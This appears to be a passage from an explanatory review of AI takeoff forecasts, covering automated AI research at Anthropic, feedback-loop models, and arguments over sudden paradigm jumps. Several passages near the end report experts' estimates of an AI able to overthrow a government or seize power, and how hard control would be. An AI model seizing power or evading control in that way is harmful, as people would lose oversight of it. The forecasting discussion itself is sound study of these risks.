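Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought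 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Measures of how busy researchers are show larger gains than measures of progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. In METR's (2026) survey of people who use AI tools, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

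### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model of AI research in December 2025. Its main inputs are human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments, which together produce better software. Better software and more computing power for training then produce a more capable AI, which joins the research.

The model distinguishes between coding and research taste. An AI that codes well lets a company set up experiments faster. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results, so it makes each experiment more valuable. The first milestone in the forecasts is an automated coder, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and can do without human colleagues.

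After that, better coding helps less and less, because computing power limits how many experiments the company can run. The speed of takeoff then depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the December model's central settings, taste does not improve quite fast enough, and each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. Computing power also keeps growing in the model, so progress can be rapid even when taste improves too slowly to shorten the doublings.

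The group's forecasts have changed considerably since then. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2031. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's central date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. By August, Kokotajlo saw an even chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

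That month, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also added a new way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, since nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to it. They subtract one from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. METR's survey shows how sensitive this kind of calculation can be. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The part above one doubled about every seven months in the first year, but their forecast implies a doubling time of about twenty months in the second.

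METR's assessment then changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4 percent. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

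They reached this estimate in several ways. Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations from their full model that match the new acceleration gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the simulations must also match a slower pace in May.

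The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods start from the same recent data about Anthropic. Keeping only the matching simulations is also risky when the measurement is so uncertain. If the model's 4 percent probability for such a fast pace was correct, the new evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under a fast pace as under a slower one to make the two equally probable. The modellers may be right to trust METR over their own earlier settings, but they say they could not firmly establish why the model was wrong. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below one half in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

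### A loop five to ten times too weak

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) reaches a very different conclusion. Naam expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

| Assumption | Lifland and colleagues | Naam |
|---|---|---|
| Current effect of AI | progress is 1.7 times as fast, inferred from METR's work at Anthropic | a weak loop, inferred partly from OpenAI's data |
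| Difficulty of new ideas | rises, but better research taste may outpace it | rises so much that better AI may only maintain the pace |
| Computing power | continues to grow along a projected path | must grow exponentially to keep progress going |
| Gains on tests | a useful guide to research ability | overstate progress on real research |

Naam's estimate uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In *RSI Simulator*, Robinson (2026) presents a game inspired by the same paper and warns that such models depend heavily on their input values. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of AIs working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. In Jones's equation, this would mean a low λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many AI researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

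The two sides disagree about facts as well as theory. On the simplest reading, Naam's estimate puts the product ab between 0.1 and 0.2. When computing power grows steadily, a loop below the threshold eventually raises the rate of progress to

1 / (1 − ab)

times its old value. This comes to between 1.11 and 1.25 for Naam's loop, while a 1.7-fold acceleration needs a product of at least 0.41. Naam's figure therefore fits only the bottom of METR's range, since 80 percent of the acceleration in a 1.3-fold pace leaves a factor of 1.24.

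Naam wrote before METR's assessment appeared, and the claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong. Naam's loop may be several times too weak to describe Anthropic, but the doubt about a runaway remains justified because a product of 0.41 is still well below 1.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

In evolutionary terms, AI most obviously helps with variation, because it can suggest thousands of changes to a training method and write the code for each. Selection is harder to speed up, since finding out which changes work takes computing power and time.

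Suppose one idea in fifty improves an AI, and a company can run 100 full-scale tests a month. If it picks ideas at random, it finds about two improvements a month, and having ten times as many ideas to choose from makes no difference. Now suppose an AI reviewer approves 80 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. About 14 of the 100 tests then succeed, provided the company has nearly 900 ideas a month to review. If the reviewer instead approves 40 percent of the bad ideas, only about four succeed. Generating more ideas is therefore useful when the company can also screen them well without full-scale tests.

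Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related point with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With the same computers, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. A company whose researchers have become more productive will want more computers to test their ideas, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. AI could still be said to have caused the acceleration if it gave the company a reason to buy the computers, but this feedback is slower than software improving itself because it depends on chip factories and budgets. With computing fixed and capability measured by the number of AI researchers, b is 0.55, and progress runs away only if a is greater than 1.8.

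Some results take much longer to judge than others. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model predict text better, but may need months to learn whether it makes a large one more useful to scientists. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to include this difference. It assumes that AI gets better at judging which small experiments will work at full scale six times faster than it gets better at judging whether a higher score means anything outside the test. Under this assumption, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. That is only 20 months later than the June 2027 date the model gives if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate.

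Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that companies can automate research tasks without automating progress. He was responding to a chart of how much of Anthropic's research AI now does. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off, and the companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand it over to AI. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to notice mistakes and stay in control.

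Science as a whole may have the same problem. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while, by most measures, collective progress has slowed. If every laboratory uses similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike, which in an evolutionary model would mean that the additional variants differ less from one another. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of research within a few years, which would make good ideas the scarce input.

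These arguments are strongest if judgement stays the same, but AI may improve it too. In the example, a better reviewer raised the number of successful tests sevenfold with the same computing power. Simulations and small training runs can also replace some large runs, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. METR's latest results on designing tests suggest that AI's judgement is improving, but not that it is good yet. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

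Better judgement also has a limit. In the example, a perfect reviewer would make all 100 tests succeed, 50 times the original number. Beyond that, progress could speed up only if the company ran more tests or each success brought a larger gain. Narayanan's software precedent concerns tools that help people, and an AI that could choose research goals well would be a different case. Narayanan (2026) accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that recursive self-improvement could bring a discontinuity, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

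### Telling a runaway from a faster trend

Acceleration alone does not show a runaway, because a new technological paradigm can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

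Feedback can also speed up progress for years and then stop doing so. Suppose growth in computing power and staff would by itself double the total number of trials every year, and that feedback from AI switches on at full strength on a particular day. The pace of progress after t years, as a multiple of the old pace, is

1 / (1 − ab + ab × 2^(−t))

| Product ab | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
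|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 27 | no limit |

When the product is below 1, the pace itself follows an S-curve and settles at a higher level. A measured pace of 1.7 could come from a product of 0.41 that has had its full effect, a product of 0.8 after a year, or a product of 1.1 after about eight months. A year later, the pace would be about 1.7 in the first case, 2.5 in the second and 4 in the third. Real automation is gradual, so these differences would take longer to appear, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish the first two cases.

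Once AI does nearly all the research, a company could learn more about whether progress is a runaway by keeping its research computing constant for a while. Progress would slow in percentage terms if the feedback loop were below the threshold for a runaway, and would keep accelerating if it were above. If progress speeds up only while the company keeps buying computers, that is evidence for a faster trend rather than a runaway, although the trend could still be very fast.

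Records of experiments would show whether selection is limiting progress. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas but the number that pass a full-scale test barely rises, the extra variation contributes little to progress. Runaway progress would require more successes per unit of computing power, gains that also appear in work without quick feedback, and shorter intervals between AI generations. If those intervals stop shrinking, capability can grow faster than exponentially only if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

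## Could a new kind of AI cause a sudden jump?

Feedback from automated research would make progress faster, but AI would still pass through every intermediate level of capability. A sudden jump is more likely to come from a new paradigm, if somebody finds a way of building AI that works far better than today's language models almost from the start. Chips and aircraft went through several paradigm changes, most of which barely show in records of their performance. People who expect AI to be different think general intelligence depends on an insight nobody has had yet.

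### A missing insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump is the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly all the same biological machinery, but chimpanzees are nowhere near able to travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities at once. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, he argued that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary technology might have far less than a tenth of the effect of one with all of it.

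He also uses the example of a nuclear reactor. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium produces k new ones on average, and a weak source adds S neutrons in every generation. While k is below 1, the number of neutrons settles at

S / (1 − k)

The pile multiplies the source by 10 when k is 0.9, by 100 when it is 0.99 and by 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k passes 1, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it.

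Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, predicted roughly which layer of the pile would start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They counted neutrons as they added each layer and plotted one divided by the count, which falls towards zero as k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, approaches 1. They could predict a sharp change by extending this trend because they knew from theory which quantity to plot. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so an AI forecaster would not know which quantity to track.

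*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives an example from AI. Go programs could not win a match against even the weakest professionals, and about a year later they no longer lost to the strongest. Match results exaggerate such changes, as they did in chess, but this jump was real. By DeepMind's figures, the 2015 version of AlphaGo was about 1,200 Elo points above the best commercial program, enough to win 99.9 percent of games, and a version running on a single machine was still about 960 points ahead. Most of AlphaGo's techniques were already known, and the jump came from combining them and adding computing power. However, Go had attracted far less money than language models do now, so other teams had done less to improve their programs before AlphaGo.

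### From useless to superhuman in two years

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the human brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system with about a hundred million repeating units. Humans invented farming and rockets with the same brain design they had used to cope with life on the African savannah, and the instructions for that design fit in a small genome.

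Language models became useful early because they learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Such an AI would attract little attention until it could do something that language models can't, and by then its developers would have done most of the hard research. Byrnes estimates that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time, and might happen within a single training run.

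He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which needs millions of person-years of research to cover the same ground. A rough formula from Nick Bostrom makes the difference clear:

speed of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improvement

Takeoff is fast in *AI 2027* because AI systems doing research add an enormous amount of effort, whereas in Byrnes's account the remaining work is easy. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years without any help from AI.

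The figure of 30 person-years is a guess, and a simple core does not guarantee quick development. The central ideas of a language model would fit in a short manual, but thousands of people spent years turning them into today's products. Byrnes replies that much of that work was needed only because language models depend heavily on data and computing power. Developers might also combine a brain-like system with a language model. The system would then be useful earlier and improve more gradually.

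Byrnes also guesses that a human-level AI could be trained on roughly one gaming graphics card. The guess depends on his view of what the brain computes. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that fame and money do not always bring a quick discovery. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. His point still holds, because the problem had lasted more than 160 years. But the proof fits badly with his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research aids, comparable to search engines and programming tools.

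### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly weaker AI first, and that AI will already have transformed the world by the time a superintelligence arrives. Investors have a strong reason to fund the weaker AI. If a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have made a fortune by spending half as much on a weaker AI that transformed the economy.

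Christiano thinks the chimpanzee example shows what happens when nobody is trying to improve a particular ability. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for building spacecraft, so there was no pressure for them to become gradually better engineers. AI developers are trying to make their models useful, and should have many partial successes along the way. Astral Codex Ten supports Christiano's case with a chart of British economic output, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth curve. But such a broad total would look smooth even if some technologies had jumped.

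Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version will come first, but thinks it might arrive only hours or weeks before the stronger one. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep the weaker version from having much effect on the economy. The two therefore disagree about how long the intermediate stage will last and how noticeable it will be.

Christiano's argument depends on where the investment goes. Thousands of researchers are looking for improvements to language models, so they are unlikely to miss a large one for long. Far fewer are working on brain-like AI, where Byrnes expects the jump. Heavy investment in one paradigm need not make the change to the next one gradual, as with the shift from ocean liners to aircraft.

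### A fast takeoff without a jump

Even perfectly steady growth can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose people's output stays at 1, while the output of AI, A, starts out tiny and is multiplied by g every year. World output is 1 + A, and it doubles over the coming year when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1 / (g − 2)

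| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, compared with people's output | Growth of world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows much more than threefold a year, even if output never departs from its exponential trend. Christiano gives the same threshold, about threefold, in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but almost all of that probability was on scenarios close to the threshold. He gave less than 10 percent to AI more or less skipping the intermediate stages.

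By November 2026, Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Together, the two figures suggest he thinks such an AI, if built, would have about a 30% chance of seizing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work catches up.

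These forecasts are about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, so they don't require the kind of sudden insight Yudkowsky describes. But they are hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 prediction. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, or 13 percent over four years. If a superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon began doubling output every year, there would be no time for the four-year doubling that Christiano expected to come first.

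Some people whose central forecasts are much later also take a rapid change seriously. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will take AI past every human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50 percent.

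### Old techniques in new uses

The management researcher Daniel Levinthal argued in 1998 that many apparent breakthroughs are old techniques applied to a new use. He called this speciation, by analogy with a population of animals that becomes a new species after moving to a separate habitat. The technique may hardly change at first, but it then develops quickly because its new users want different things from it and may have much more money. Levinthal's main case was radio. Heinrich Hertz built his equipment in the 1880s to test a theory about electromagnetic waves, Guglielmo Marconi adapted the technique to send telegraph messages, and later engineers used it for broadcasting.

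The rise of neural networks fits this account well. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and banks were using similar ones to read cheques in the 1990s. Graphics processors developed separately, to draw video games. In 2009 researchers at Stanford found that a graphics processor could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 AlexNet trained for about six days on two gaming cards, which would have taken more than a year at one-seventieth of the speed.

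AlexNet used some newer techniques, but its basic design was more than twenty years old. It raised image-recognition scores by about three years' worth of progress at once, but a forecaster who followed neural networks and graphics processors could have seen the two being combined.

The Transformer later followed a similar path. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released three years later, took about 14,000 times as much computing power to train as the largest Transformer in the original paper. The spectacular results came only after companies had spent heavily on computing power, which took time and gave other people a chance to notice.

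If the next paradigm also begins as an obscure technique that needs a large budget, its progress will probably be visible. Byrnes's scenario differs because his brain-like AI would need hardly any budget.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back for decades because the available hardware and software did not suit them. Hooker describes how Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, while a paper the following year reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

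Language models are now the winners. Chip makers design their products for the large matrix multiplications that Transformers need, programmers write their software around the same operations, and new researchers learn the skills companies are hiring for. Each of these makes Transformers more attractive to the next user, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Hooker's example of a loser is the capsule network, an alternative design for image recognition whose operations ran poorly on existing chips. She estimated that developing a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years.

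This could delay a better approach. Suppose a new design needs a hundredth as much computing power as a Transformer, but current chips run it at a hundredth of their usual speed. A laboratory that compares the two will find that they take equally long to run, and will have no reason to switch. If somebody then builds the right chip, the hundredfold gain would equal more than three years of growth in training budgets at the recent rate. But factories would need time to produce the new chips in large numbers, so the rest of the industry would have some warning.

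Lock-in could also make a jump larger, because companies have already bought enormous numbers of chips for language models, and a new approach that ran well on them could use them immediately. The increase in computing power from the first Transformer to GPT-3 took three years, partly because companies had to raise money and build larger systems. A successor to the Transformer discovered today could get a similar increase in its second training run.

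The first effect is likely to dominate if the new approach needs unusual chips or software. The second is more likely to dominate if the approach runs on existing chips, improves as soon as it gets more of them, and has an owner who can move chips from other work. An approach that learns only through a long sequence of experiences might not benefit much from extra chips during training, but its developers could still run many copies of the finished AI.

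Byrnes's scenario still involves most of the jump, without most of the delay. If one gaming card is enough for training, no chip maker needs to cooperate, and the main obstacle is that few people are working on the right idea. He expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He also thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known, so inspecting the largest data centres would do little to stop them.

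### Who is betting on another paradigm?

Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review for RAND, sort forecasters into three groups.

| Group | What its members expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | more computing power and AI-assisted research will be enough for human-level AI | late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | deep learning needs significant new ideas as well | 2030s or 2040s, or after 2050 for the most sceptical |
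| Economic sceptics | AI will change the economy slowly, whatever it can do | economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptics disagree with the others about a separate question, since someone can expect human-level AI soon and still expect businesses to adopt it slowly. The review does not count the people in each group. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

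LeCun is the best-known advocate of a new paradigm. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs. He argues that models that generate text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation, trying to predict an abstract description of what it will observe rather than every detail. For a video of a falling cup, this might mean predicting that the cup will break without predicting the position of every fragment.

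In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He has also said that it will arrive gradually. Byrnes also gives a fairly distant date, probably 5 to 25 years away, but he expects an extremely sharp takeoff. Someone who believes that AI needs a new paradigm could therefore expect either a jump or gradual progress.

### Absorbed into the existing approach

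Supporters of scaling can reply that AI companies have absorbed every recent change. For reasoning training, which might have looked like a new paradigm in 2024, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to a language model that used the same kind of design and chips as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. On one test, the gain equaled about five months of progress. In Anderson and Tushman's terms, this was a breakthrough that built on existing firms' skills.

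This record supports Christiano, but it is biased towards changes that were easy to incorporate. Companies are much more likely to try ideas that work with their current models and chips, so the record contains little evidence about ideas that don't. Its support for Christiano also depends partly on how "the existing approach" is defined. If the 'approach' includes anything that companies later add to a language model, no discovery could show that it was insufficient.

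### What would favour each side?

Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. His case for a new paradigm will weaken if they keep improving at long projects that require judgement, and strengthen if they stall at such projects despite much larger budgets. A stall would not show that the new paradigm will arrive suddenly, though.

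The early history of any rival approach would be more informative about a jump. Christiano's view implies that the first versions will be modest products, or parts of existing ones, and that several companies will have something similar within months. If a small team went from toy demonstrations to expert-level work in one step, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. The lack of impressive brain-like AI today is only weak evidence against it, because he expects such systems to look unimpressive until shortly before the jump.

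Researchers can also compare how quickly designs improve as they get more computing power. Suppose a new design is one-tenth as efficient as a Transformer in a thousand-dollar experiment, but its relative efficiency doubles whenever the budget rises tenfold. It will catch up at about 2,100 times the original budget, or roughly 2.1 million dollars, which a large AI company can afford. Anyone who measured the trend in small experiments could predict this before paying for the large one. They could not use the same method to predict the success of a design that performs badly at every size until somebody finds one missing part.
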